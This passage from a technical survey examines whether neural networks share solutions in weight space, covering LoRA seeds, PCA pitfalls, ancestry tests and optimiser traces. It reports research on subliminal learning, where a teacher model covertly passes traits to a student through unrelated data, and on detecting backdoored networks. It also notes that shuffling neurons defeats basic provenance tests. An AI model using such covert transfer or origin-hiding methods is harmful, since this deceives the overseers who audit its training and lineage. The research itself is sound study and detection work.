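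This result partly reflects selection, because training or the training data guided the choice among an enormous number of permutations. In convolutional networks, a design widely used for images, averages of untrained networks did not perform notably better than chance after the same procedure. A barrier also usually remained between trained convolutional networks, and it grew with a larger learning rate. Benzing and colleagues read this as a sign that training can reach genuinely different solutions.

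The baseline matters even more when many networks need aligning at once. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a current method that computes an average network, reorders every network to match it, and repeats. Each network contributes to the average it is matched to, so even random networks should end up closer to their average than they began.

### Dominant directions that mean little

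PCA searches for the directions with the greatest variance rather than searching through permutations. It can find a few dominant directions for reasons unrelated to a common solution.

The simplest way for a measure to create similarity is to use too few networks. Two points always lie on a line, three in a plane, and n in n − 1 dimensions. If we draw 20 networks at random from a space of a million dimensions, 19 principal components will explain 100% of their variance. This doesn't mean that 19 numbers are enough to describe any network, because a twenty-first random network would have only about 0.002% of its variance in those directions. Pooling the columns of the matrices, as Kaushik and colleagues do, avoids this limit by supplying many more points, although columns from the same network aren't independent of each other.

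If we don't subtract the mean, fine-tunes of the same base model can appear to share a direction of change when they don't. Suppose a base model has two weights, both 100, and four fine-tunes end at (101, 100), (99, 100), (100, 101) and (100, 99). Measured from zero, one direction accounts for 99.998% of the squared length of these points, but that direction only points from zero to the base model. After we subtract the mean, the points are one step right, left, up and down, and two components explain 50% each, so the fine-tunes had no preferred direction.

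The result also depends on which mean is subtracted. Kaushik and colleagues subtract a single average column from every column of every network. If all the networks come from one base model, their corresponding columns will still be nearly identical, and PCA will mostly describe how the base model's own columns differ. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that centring each weight separately across the networks would remove the base model, and that their algorithm does not do this. LoRA products (BA) avoid this problem because they leave out the base weights.

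LoRA products, however, have low rank by construction. A rank-8 update to a matrix with 4,096 rows uses at most 8 of 4,096 possible directions, and ten such updates use at most 80, whatever the adapters have learned. Some methods also build in a shared subspace. In *VeRA* (2023), by Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, A and B are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the scale of each of their rows. On the language model RoBERTa-large, with rank 256, every row of every update is a combination of the same 256 random rows, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. All adapters made with the same seed share that subspace, because it comes from a random number generator and not from training.

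VeRA matched LoRA's average score of 87.8 on a set of language tasks while training 61,000 weights instead of 800,000. So many adapters can share a subspace that is good enough for their tasks, even if the tasks don't require that particular subspace.

Points collected along a path are another source of misleading PCA results. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walker who takes every step in a random direction. They proved that, for a long walk in very many dimensions, component k explains a share

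6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first component therefore explains 61%, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%. The walker has no destination. But each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so positions close in time are close in space, and a few broad bends account for most of the variation.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then followed the weights of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, through training. The pattern resembled a random walk with a steady drift, and the drift made the first component even more dominant. Dominant components are therefore expected in snapshots of a single training run, or in a chain of models each fine-tuned from the last. The formula does not apply to the final weights of separate runs. When the points in their analysis were fully independent, the expected variance was spread evenly over the components.

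A baseline for PCA therefore has to reproduce the way the points were collected. Kaushik and colleagues plot a reference line for networks with independent subspaces, but networks that share only a training recipe could also show more similarity than that line.

### Far above chance and close to nothing

Comparison with a baseline can show that similarity is real even when it is small. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. They compared the adapters' weight updates, the matrix products BA, by their cosine, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite updates. For each pair of adapters, they averaged the cosine over the 224 matrices that each adapter changes. Across all 11,175 pairs, the mean of these averages was 0.0066,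 and every average was between 0.004 and 0.013.

Random updates of the same shapes would have cosines around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.00002. The observed mean cosine of 0.0066 is about 330 times that, and even the least similar pair is 192 standard deviations above zero, so chance can't explain the similarity. But a cosine of 0.0066 corresponds to an angle of 89.6 degrees, so the updates are nearly perpendicular, and one adapter's update accounts for only about 0.004% of the squared size of another's.

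For merging adapters, 0.0066 is practically zero. Averaging 25 updates at right angles to each other shrinks each one to 1/25 of its original size, and the other 24 add up to √24/25 of that original size. Any one adapter's contribution is therefore about a fifth as large as the rest combined.

Two adapters can learn the same thing and still have a cosine near zero. Pulici and colleagues calculated the expected cosine for two adapters that receive exactly the same training signal G but start from different random matrices A. As long as A barely moves, B grows in proportion to GAᵀ, so the update is proportional to GAᵀA. Multiplying G by AᵀA keeps roughly the part of G that lies in a random 8-dimensional subspace of the layer's input space. For two such subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the expected cosine is about 8/4,096, or 0.002, which is close to the average of 0.0018 over all the matrices.

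Adapters that had learned the same thing would thus have a cosine of only 0.0018, and the measured value is nearly four times higher. Pulici and colleagues take this as a sign that the A matrices moved towards input directions that all the adapters share. Those directions might come from the base model, the hyperparameters or the question-answering template, all of which are the same across the adapters.

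Pulici and colleagues also asked whether adapters for similar articles have more similar subspaces. Across the 11,175 pairs of adapters, the correlation between subspace overlap and topic similarity was 0.122. To test this correlation, they shuffled the article labels among the 150 adapters 10,000 times. They did not shuffle the pairs, because each adapter belongs to 149 of them and so the pairs are not independent.

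Suppose we compare four adapters, which form six pairs. If the first adapter trained badly and overlaps little with the others, the three pairs that include it will all have low values. Shuffling the adapter labels keeps those three values attached to a single adapter, as they would be in any real experiment. Shuffling the pairs scatters the values as though they were unrelated, which makes chance correlations look smaller than they are.

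If the 11,175 pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 1/√11,175, or 0.0095, and the correlation of 0.122 would be almost 13 standard deviations above zero. Shuffling the labels across adapters gives a different chance baseline, and the correlation is 4.4 standard deviations above it. That is still strong evidence of a link, but topic accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in overlap. The shuffle doesn't test the mean cosine, which is 0.0066 however the labels are assigned.

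Whether a similarity this small matters depends on the use. These faint differences are enough to sort adapters by subject. Of each adapter's six nearest neighbours by distance between updates, 71% came from the same field, such as law or biology, against 16% expected by chance. But when Pulici and colleagues used the same distances to choose a substitute for a missing adapter, they found no clear difference between the chosen adapter and a random one in how well it recalled the article's facts. The test covered only 30 articles, so they could not rule out a sizeable advantage.

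## Shared starting weights: seeds and common ancestors

The seed determines the random numbers in a LoRA adapter's initial A matrix, so two adapters made with the same seed have identical A matrices before training. Some researchers found that A matrices were still similar after training on different tasks, and took this as a sign of knowledge common to the tasks.

### A matrices that looked alike

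Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *HydraLoRA*, trained separate adapters for the language model LLaMA2-7B to summarise text, answer questions about it and extract information from it. They plotted the trained matrices with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring high-dimensional points close together in a two-dimensional plot. The A matrices for the three tasks overlapped, while the B matrices were easy to tell apart. They wrote that "the parameters of matrix A from different heads tend to converge", where a head is one of the adapters. They interpreted A as capturing what the tasks have in common and B as capturing what is specific to each. They then designed an adapter with a single A for all tasks and several Bs.

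The caption of their plot gives only one random seed, 42. If all three adapters used it, the same plot before training would have shown their A matrices overlapping perfectly. Tian and colleagues suggest that the difference between A and B is an artefact of how LoRA initialises them, but in the same sentence they describe A as capturing commonalities.

Separating the two explanations requires varying the task and the seed independently. Zhu and colleagues did this with the language model RoBERTa-large. They used five different seeds to train adapters on one task, which was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also trained adapters on that task and three others, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, once from fixed starting weights and once from random ones.

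| Comparison | A matrices | B matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different seeds | Dissimilar | Similar |
| Different tasks, same seed | Similar | Dissimilar |
| Different tasks, different seeds | Dissimilar | Dissimilar |

The A matrices were similar only when the seed was the same, and the B matrices only when the task was the same. The second row reproduces the HydraLoRA finding. In the third row, the tasks still differ, but the A matrices are no longer similar.

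Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, repeated the test on the model and dataset that Tian and colleagues used. They trained rank-8 adapters on classification and on summarisation, with the same seed or different seeds. They then scored the overlap between the subspaces of each pair of matrices from 0 to 1. Before training, two A matrices from the same seed score 1, and two from different seeds score about 0.002, the chance level for rank 8 in 4,096 dimensions.

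Training changed this very little. A matrices from the same seed remained highly similar even when trained on different tasks, and those from different seeds had little similarity even when trained on the same task. Ban and Ji compared an adapter near the start and at the end of training, and found that A had hardly changed while B had changed a lot. They saw the same pattern when they split the data between two simulated clients, each with 1,493 examples from different tasks.

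These results refute the claim that A matrices converge because they encode shared knowledge, but not every claim about shared structure in adapters, because B behaves differently. Ban and Ji found that when the seeds differed, B matrices were more alike than A matrices, both on the same task and across different tasks. Zhu and colleagues found B matrices alike only on the same task. The disagreement may come from the choice of tasks, since Ban and Ji took both of theirs from one dataset and used the same instruction template for both. Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, offer some support for this explanation. They compared the subspaces of B in adapters for six small tasks and found the most overlap between similar tasks, such as counting the letters in a list and counting the numbers in a list. They report that this similarity is robust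 to changes in initialisation.

Sharing A can still be useful in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, HydraLoRA scored 47.2%, against 46.9% for separate adapters with twice as many trained weights. But Zhu and colleagues froze A at random values in Llama-2-7B, trained only B, at rank 64, and scored 46.5%, against 44.8% for ordinary rank-32 adapters with about as many trained weights. So a single A may serve many tasks because almost any A will do. Ban and Ji's method does the reverse, sharing one B among several As, and averaged 67.1 on a mixture of eight language tasks, against 66.5 for HydraLoRA.

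### Why the starting point stays visible

B starts at zero, so everything in it after training was learned. A contains its random starting numbers plus whatever training added, which is usually little. The first training step doesn't change A, because B is still zero.

The way B grows suggests why it depends less on the seed. After one step of plain gradient descent, B is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is again the training signal. Suppose G has rank 1, so that G = uvᵀ for some column u and row vᵀ. Then

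GAᵀ = u(Av)ᵀ

Every column of B is a multiple of u, and the seed that sets the random numbers in A affects only the multiples. Real training signals have more than one direction and change during training, so real B matrices agree only partly. Because u depends on the base model as well as the task, when B matrices from different seeds agree, the seed can't be the cause but the base model could be.

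Fine-tuning without LoRA leaves an even clearer trace of the start. Suppose two networks have weights Φ₀ + Δ₁ and Φ₀ + Δ₂, where the two changes are perpendicular to each other and to the base weights Φ₀. If each change is ρ times as long as Φ₀, the cosine similarity of the two networks is

1 / (1 + ρ²)

When the changes are a tenth as long as the base weights Φ₀, the cosine is 0.99, even though the two networks have learned unrelated things. The cosine falls to 0.5 only when the changes are as long as Φ₀, and to 0.1 only when they are three times as long. A high cosine between the full weights of two fine-tunes therefore mostly measures how little they moved from the base weights.

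### One low-loss region per base model

Fine-tunes of one base model can also seem to share a common solution because a straight line in weight space between two of them usually passes only through working networks. For networks trained from scratch, such a line usually crosses a loss barrier unless their neurons are reordered first.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 how early in training this property can appear. They trained an image network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they copied ResNet-20 before any training, the two finished networks had a barrier between them despite their identical starting weights. When they copied it after about 3% of training, there was no barrier. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, needed about 20%. These networks therefore needed a short period of shared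 training, as well as a shared seed, to finish without a barrier between them.

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a long period of training. Behnam Neyshabur, Hanie Sedghi and Chiyuan Zhang reported, also in 2020, that there was no barrier between such networks. They did find a barrier between networks trained on the same data from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

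Almog Gueta and colleagues extended these findings to language models in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on many datasets and found that networks fine-tuned on the same dataset formed a tight cluster in weight space, inside a looser cluster of networks fine-tuned for the same kind of task. Models with weights between those of the fine-tuned networks often performed as well or better. Fine-tuning from the centre of this region matched or beat fine-tuning from the original pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets.

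Distance explains part of this. Suppose two networks are a distance d apart, and the second derivative of the loss along the line between them is never below −λ. Then the loss can rise above the straight line joining its two end values by at most λd²/8. If two fine-tunes are ten times closer together than two independently trained networks, their limit is a hundred times lower for the same λ. Fine-tunes also inherit the order of their neurons from the base model, so they can be averaged without first searching for a permutation that matches their neurons.

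The absence of a barrier between fine-tunes is useful for merging them, but it is weak evidence for a common solution because pretraining had already put them in the same region. The clusters that Gueta and colleagues found within that region are more interesting. All the networks shared a base model, so it cannot explain why some were closer than others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

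Shared starting weights also affect what one network can learn from another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait of a "teacher" model, such as a love of owls, by training on data the teacher wrote that has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher told to be obsessed with cats while it continues sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on the teacher's numbers may later name the cat as its favourite animal.

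Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Among OpenAI's models, the exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass on a preference to each other. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that the two had the same initialisation, which would explain the exception.

They also proved a theorem. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises it, if the teacher and student have the same initialisation, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in expectation. A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Let the teacher's weights be the shared start plus a small change δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that gives the effect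 of each weight on each output. A student that reduces the squared difference by gradient descent changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the gap between the outputs also includes every other difference between the two models. The expression is then no longer a sum of squares, so the step may point away from the teacher.

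Later experiments have found the effect between models with different starting weights, even though it isn't guaranteed there. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models whose starting weights, among other things, they could vary. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among pairs of Pythia-160M models that differed in both starting weights and data order, they found 5,010 such students, where chance would rarely produce more than 586. Transfer also occurred between different architectures.

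But the effect was far weaker without a shared start. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that made the students worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs when students learned from the teacher's full table of next-word probabilities instead of its text. This is less surprising because the table includes the probability of the animal's own name.

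Larger models show a similar difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The student with the teacher's base model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested for transfer of a skill, counting letters, and found none between different base models. Students with the teacher's base model gained up to 32.5 percentage points, whereas a student with a different base reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control.

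A possible reason is that the same trait corresponds to different directions inside different models. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to produce a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that these vectors helped a model predict the teacher's text most reliably when the vector and the text came from the same model.

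Shared starting weights make subliminal learning much easier, but they are not strictly necessary or always sufficient. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), every student had the same base model as its teacher, but the results varied. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for its control. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait tested, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored.

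### Testing for common descent

If shared starting weights leave such durable traces, we should be able to detect them in finished models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for this. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the weights of two models are independent. The tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models trained on identical data from separate random starts count as independent, and so does a model trained from scratch on another's outputs.

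The tests use the permutation symmetry of hidden neurons. In a randomly initialised network, every ordering of the neurons is equally likely, and standard optimisers treat a neuron the same way wherever it is in the list. Training is therefore exactly as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the model itself. If a second model is unrelated to the first, it should resemble the first model no more than it resembles shuffled copies of it. If one is a fine-tune of the other, neuron 17 in the first should still resemble neuron 17 in the second, because fine-tuning generally leaves the neurons in the same order.

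A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. To obtain one, the researcher shuffles the first model 99 times and measures the similarity of each copy to the second model. If the original is more similar to the second model than every copy is, it ranks first out of 100 and the p-value is 0.01. Getting a much smaller value this way would take far more shuffles, so Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also devised a faster test. It pairs each neuron in one model with its best match in the other and checks whether the pairs are in the same order in both models. For unrelated models, the order of the matches is random, so the test gives an exact p-value without shuffling. The results from all layers can then be combined into one.

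They ran the tests on 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of the pairs the models had a common ancestor, and the faster test identified all 69. In the examples they list, the p-values were too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the models was Llemma, a model for mathematics made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to pretrain Llama 2. The test still detected its descent. In a separate test on larger models, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2.

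The models' outputs were a much worse guide to their ancestry. By one standard measure, Llama 2's output was closer to that of Amber, an independently trained model, than to that of its descendant CodeLlama.

A low p-value here is evidence of inheritance rather than a common solution. Two networks could independently learn the same set of neurons, but nothing would put those neurons in the same order. Scholars of old manuscripts reason similarly. Two copies of a text may both be correct because both scribes were careful, but if they have the same odd spelling mistakes in the same places, one was probably copied from the other or both from the same source.

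Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues checked this with two OLMo-architecture language models trained on the same data, but with different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens, the test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, which is no evidence of common descent. The models may well have learned similar things, but the test doesn't measure that.

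Anyone who wants to hide a model's origins can defeat the basic tests by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning. A more robust test addresses this. In many language models, two matrices feed each hidden neuron, and any shuffle has to rearrange both in the same way. The robust test finds the best match between the two models' neurons twice, once from each matrix's output, and measures whether the two matchings agree. For related models they do, even after shuffling. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It also works across architectures, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make two smaller models.

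Checks of this kind are useful even when nobody is hiding anything. The PolyPythia collection includes three models that were supposed to have the same data order as Pythia-160M but different starting weights, which would make them a good control for shared initialisation. Tang and colleagues examined the saved weights. At step 0, the distance between each model's weights and Pythia-160M's was about √2 times the length of the weight vector, as expected for two independent random starts, which are nearly perpendicular. At step 1, the weights were exactly equal to Pythia-160M's, so something had apparently reset them.

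The rows of weights for tokens that never occur in the data proved that the finished models had shared starting weights. Training only shrinks these rows, so they keep their starting direction, and that direction was the same across the models to within rounding error. A researcher who relied on the labels could have found these models similar and concluded that the similarity didn't depend on the starting weights. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements from starting weights that were actually different.

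### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, a language model from Huawei. Citing weight statistics, the group claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

For each layer, HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, which gave a profile of how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. It then correlated the profiles of different models. Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI called extraordinary and treated as a fingerprint of descent.

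Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that Pangu Pro MoE was not made by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that Huawei had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

Pangu's developers also objected to the method. They applied it to Baichuan2-13B, a third company's model, and reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with Pangu and with two Qwen models. If unrelated models regularly score that high, a correlation of 0.927 is much less remarkable than it sounds.

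High correlations are easy to get with profiles of this kind. For example, two four-layer models with standard deviations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.98, although all they have in common is that the numbers rise with depth. Real profiles have more layers, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent comparisons. Architecture, initialisation rules and optimiser settings can affect how the size of the weights changes with depth, and companies often make similar choices.

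The statistic also discards the most useful evidence. Shuffling the rows of a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation, so the permutation tests can't produce a p-value for 0.927. HonestAGI would have needed another null baseline, such as the range of correlations among many models known to be independent, with similar depths and recipes. A handful of comparisons is too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

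The correlation could not establish descent, but none of this proves that Huawei trained the model from scratch. Huawei had released Pangu's weights, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison was possible, and the difference in architecture need not have prevented it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues had already compared Mistral-7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture but reuses some of Mistral's layers. Their test identified individual matrices that the two models probably shared.

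## Traces of data, optimiser and objective in the weights

The data, optimiser and objective used in training all leave marks on the finished network, as the starting weights do. A program given only the network's final weights can often identify which data, optimiser or objective was used.

### Reading the recipe from a slice of weights

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration that a network's weights carry traces of its training recipe. They trained 16,000 small image networks, each with a randomly chosen recipe, and saved each one at 20 points during training, for a total of 320,000 snapshots. They then trained "meta-classifiers", which predict one ingredient of a network's recipe from its weights. They excluded networks that had failed to learn, and tested the meta-classifiers on networks that weren't used to train them.

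A meta-classifier given all 92,868 weights of a network could predict most ingredients of its training recipe with fairly high accuracy. It could predict the dataset (guessing would be right 20% of the time), the optimiser (33%), the activation function inside each neuron (25%), the type of starting weights (25%), and whether the images were randomly altered (50%). Only batch size, the number of examples per training step, was hard to predict.

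In a second experiment, the meta-classifiers could often identify properties of a network and its training from only 5,000 consecutive weights, taken from a random place in the network. This was about 5% of the weights on average, and the networks had many different architectures. The easiest property to identify was the rule for choosing the starting weights (not the seed), followed by the activation function and the optimiser. The dataset was harder. One rule set all the starting weights to 0.1 and another drew them with a standard deviation of 1, so it isn't surprising that the difference survived training.

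Some of these marks look superficial. A linear classifier given only summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and a few percentiles, predicted several properties almost as well as the deep meta-classifiers did. Its most useful statistics for predicting the optimiser were the percentiles of the bias weights (the constants that neurons add to their sums) in the convolutional layers. Two networks could easily differ in those percentiles and still recognise a cat in the same way.

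Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, varied the data and kept the architecture and optimiser fixed. Thousands of small networks were each trained to imitate one of five simple machines, and the best classifiers matched networks to machines with 100% accuracy, against 20% by chance. With 100 randomly generated machines, the best accuracy was 46%, against 1% by chance. Clemens also trained networks on versions of the five machines with a backdoor, a secret sequence of three inputs that inverts the next three outputs. For three machines, the best classifier told backdoored networks from normal ones at least 99% of the time. For another, six classifiers scored between 48% and 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

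When a classifier fails to recover information from weights, the information may still be there. On the 100 random machines, one of Clemens's classifiers scored 3% and another scored 46% on the same weights. *W2T* describes a similar gap for LoRA adapters, where the task was to identify which facial features appeared in an adapter's training pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, programs that read the stored A and B matrices directly scored between 0.49 and 0.61, while a program that first put each product BA into a standard form scored 0.90.

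Traces of the data are harder to interpret than traces of the optimiser. If networks trained to imitate the same machine cluster together, the cause could be their shared data or a common solution. But a classifier can identify the data from the weights even when the networks have learned hardly any solution. In *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025) trained 10,000 networks, each to detect one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or golf balls. A classifier named the right object from the weights 72% of the time, against 10% by chance, although the networks found on average only about a third of the pictures they were looking for.

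### What the optimiser leaves behind

The simplest trace of an optimiser is how far it moves the weights. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, pretrained ten image networks and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. Among the fine-tunes that performed reasonably well, those trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, ended an average distance of 448 from the pretrained network they started from. Those trained with stochastic gradient descent ended 3.2 away. Two pretrained networks were typically about 2,750 apart. Both optimisers used the same list of learning rates, which scale the size of each training step. But AdamW also rescales each weight's change according to that weight's recent gradients, so the same learning rate can produce much larger steps.

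Some optimiser traces are unrelated to distance. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once and makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. Researchers often summarise the result with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 8/4 = 2, while one with five equal values has a stable rank of 5. Doubling every weight leaves the stable rank unchanged, so it measures how evenly a matrix spreads over its directions, regardless of its overall scale.

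Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon. The weights they examined had a stable rank of 60.6 after AdamW and 139.9 after Muon, although the models' losses were close, at 3.51 and 3.48. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found a similar difference in their GPT-2 models, where the average stable rank over all linear layers was 65.75 for AdamW and 114.72 for Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports a visible difference in the singular values of a LLaMA model with half a billion weights.

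Zhang and colleagues also aligned the neurons of an AdamW model and a Muon model, then joined the two by a path through weight space with one bend, whose position they trained to keep the loss low. The loss never exceeded 3.55 at the points they measured, while the stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 to 139.9. So good language models exist across this range of stable ranks, and the two optimisers produce models at opposite ends of it. Stable rank stayed roughly constant along paths between models trained with the same optimiser. The separation can be sharper in tiny networks. For one dataset and a network with two hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues proved that the solutions favoured by AdamW and those favoured by Muon all fit the data perfectly, but that every path between the two groups passes through networks that fit it imperfectly.

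The trace an optimiser leaves in the weights can change with the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), stable rank collapsed under AdamW in a small language model but not in a small vision transformer, while Muon preserved it in both. A classifier trained on language models to associate high stable rank with Muon could therefore mistake image networks trained with AdamW for ones trained with Muon. The optimiser also affects how much of the training data can be recovered from the weights. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tried to reconstruct training images from finished weights. They succeeded with networks trained with Muon or stochastic gradient descent, but networks trained with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, were consistently more resistant.

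### Six objectives on one base model

The objective can leave as clear a trace in the weights as the optimiser does. Falk and colleagues pretrained seven of their ten image networks to predict labels, and three to recognise that two altered pictures came from the same original. Kurtosis alone, which is higher when more of the weights are extreme, separated the two groups. It averaged 0.85 in the networks trained on labels and 3.06 in the other three.

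Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with six objectives. A larger model wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The training was "offline" because all six objectives used this fixed collection. The LoRA settings and seed were also the same, so every adapter started with the same A matrix.

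Nikolich and colleagues compared the weight changes BA using the cosine between whole updates and the overlap between their top output directions. They averaged the overlap over the 144 matrices that each adapter changes. The top output direction comes from the singular value decomposition, which pairs an update's largest singular value with an input direction and an output direction. Roughly, the update responds most to activity along that input direction and adds activity along that output direction.

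| Objective | What training encourages | Overlap of top output direction with the supervised group | Cosine of whole update with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Imitating every solution, right or wrong | 0.97–0.98 | 1 |
| RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) | Imitating only the correct solutions | 0.97–0.98 | 0.98 |
| RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) | Imitating solutions, weighted by whether they are correct | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 |
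| Offline GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Favouring solutions that beat the average for the same problem | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.74 |
| DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) | Imitating every solution, with each token's loss multiplied by the probability the model already gives that token | 0.64–0.67 | 0.57 |
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Preferring the right solution to the wrong one in a pair | 0.11 | 0.06 |

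The updates from the supervised group (SFT, RFT and RIFT) are nearly identical in direction. DPO's updates are nearly perpendicular to them, but still overlap with them more than the average of about 0.025 for two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Nikolich and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B.

The objective may not explain all of this, because DPO also had a learning rate ten times smaller than the others and trained on about 1,800 pairs of solutions, while they trained on about 75,000 single solutions. Its update was 13 times shorter than theirs, but length by itself can't be responsible, because a cosine ignores length. The learning rate could be responsible, so Nikolich and colleagues trained adapters at three learning rates and with two seeds.

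When the learning rate changed tenfold, the SFT update had a cosine of about 0.55 with the original update, as large a change as switching from SFT to DFT. The cosine for DPO was much lower, at 0.06, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but DPO's smaller training set may also contribute. Nikolich and colleagues said they couldn't separate these effects. DPO training failed at higher learning rates, and they left a comparison at matched rates to future work. The DFT comparison is better evidence that the objective matters, because DFT used the same solutions, learning rate and seed as SFT and differed only in one factor in the loss.

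The seed mattered even more for the whole-update cosine. Two SFT adapters with different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, whereas SFT and RFT with the same seed reached 0.996. The difference was on the input side, as expected from the random A matrix. Across seeds, top output directions still agreed at 0.99, while top input directions agreed at 0.07. The similarity of output directions within the supervised group is therefore more robust than the whole-update cosines of 0.97 or 0.98, which depend heavily on the shared seed.

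The similarities between updates also depend on the shared solutions. Nikolich and colleagues trained an online version of GRPO, in which the model learns from solutions it writes itself. Its update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update, compared with about 0.74 for the offline version. The online run was also shorter, which could explain some of the difference, but they concluded that the agreement among offline methods comes partly from training on the same fixed text.

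Before any of this training, the base model solved 94.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic. The supervised group (SFT, RFT and RIFT) lowered that to between 87% and 88%. DPO and online GRPO, whose updates point in other directions, left it at about 94%. The direction that the supervised group shares therefore looks more like the effect of imitating one teacher's solutions than like a better way to solve the problems.

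### Readable does not mean large

If a classifier can recover a training ingredient from the weights, networks trained with that ingredient share something that other networks lack, so they can cluster even if they don't share a solution to the task. Suppose a researcher collected 500 language models, all trained with AdamW, and found a stable rank near 60 in every one. This would not show that modelling language requires weights concentrated in relatively few directions, because Zhang and colleagues' Muon model has more than twice the stable rank and a slightly lower loss.

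People who build weight classifiers for practical use have to guard against the same mistake. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to screen image-generation adapters for child sexual abuse material without running them. The researchers trained their classifiers on harmless adapters and varied how those adapters were made, to reduce the risk that the classifiers would "merely learn a fixed training recipe".

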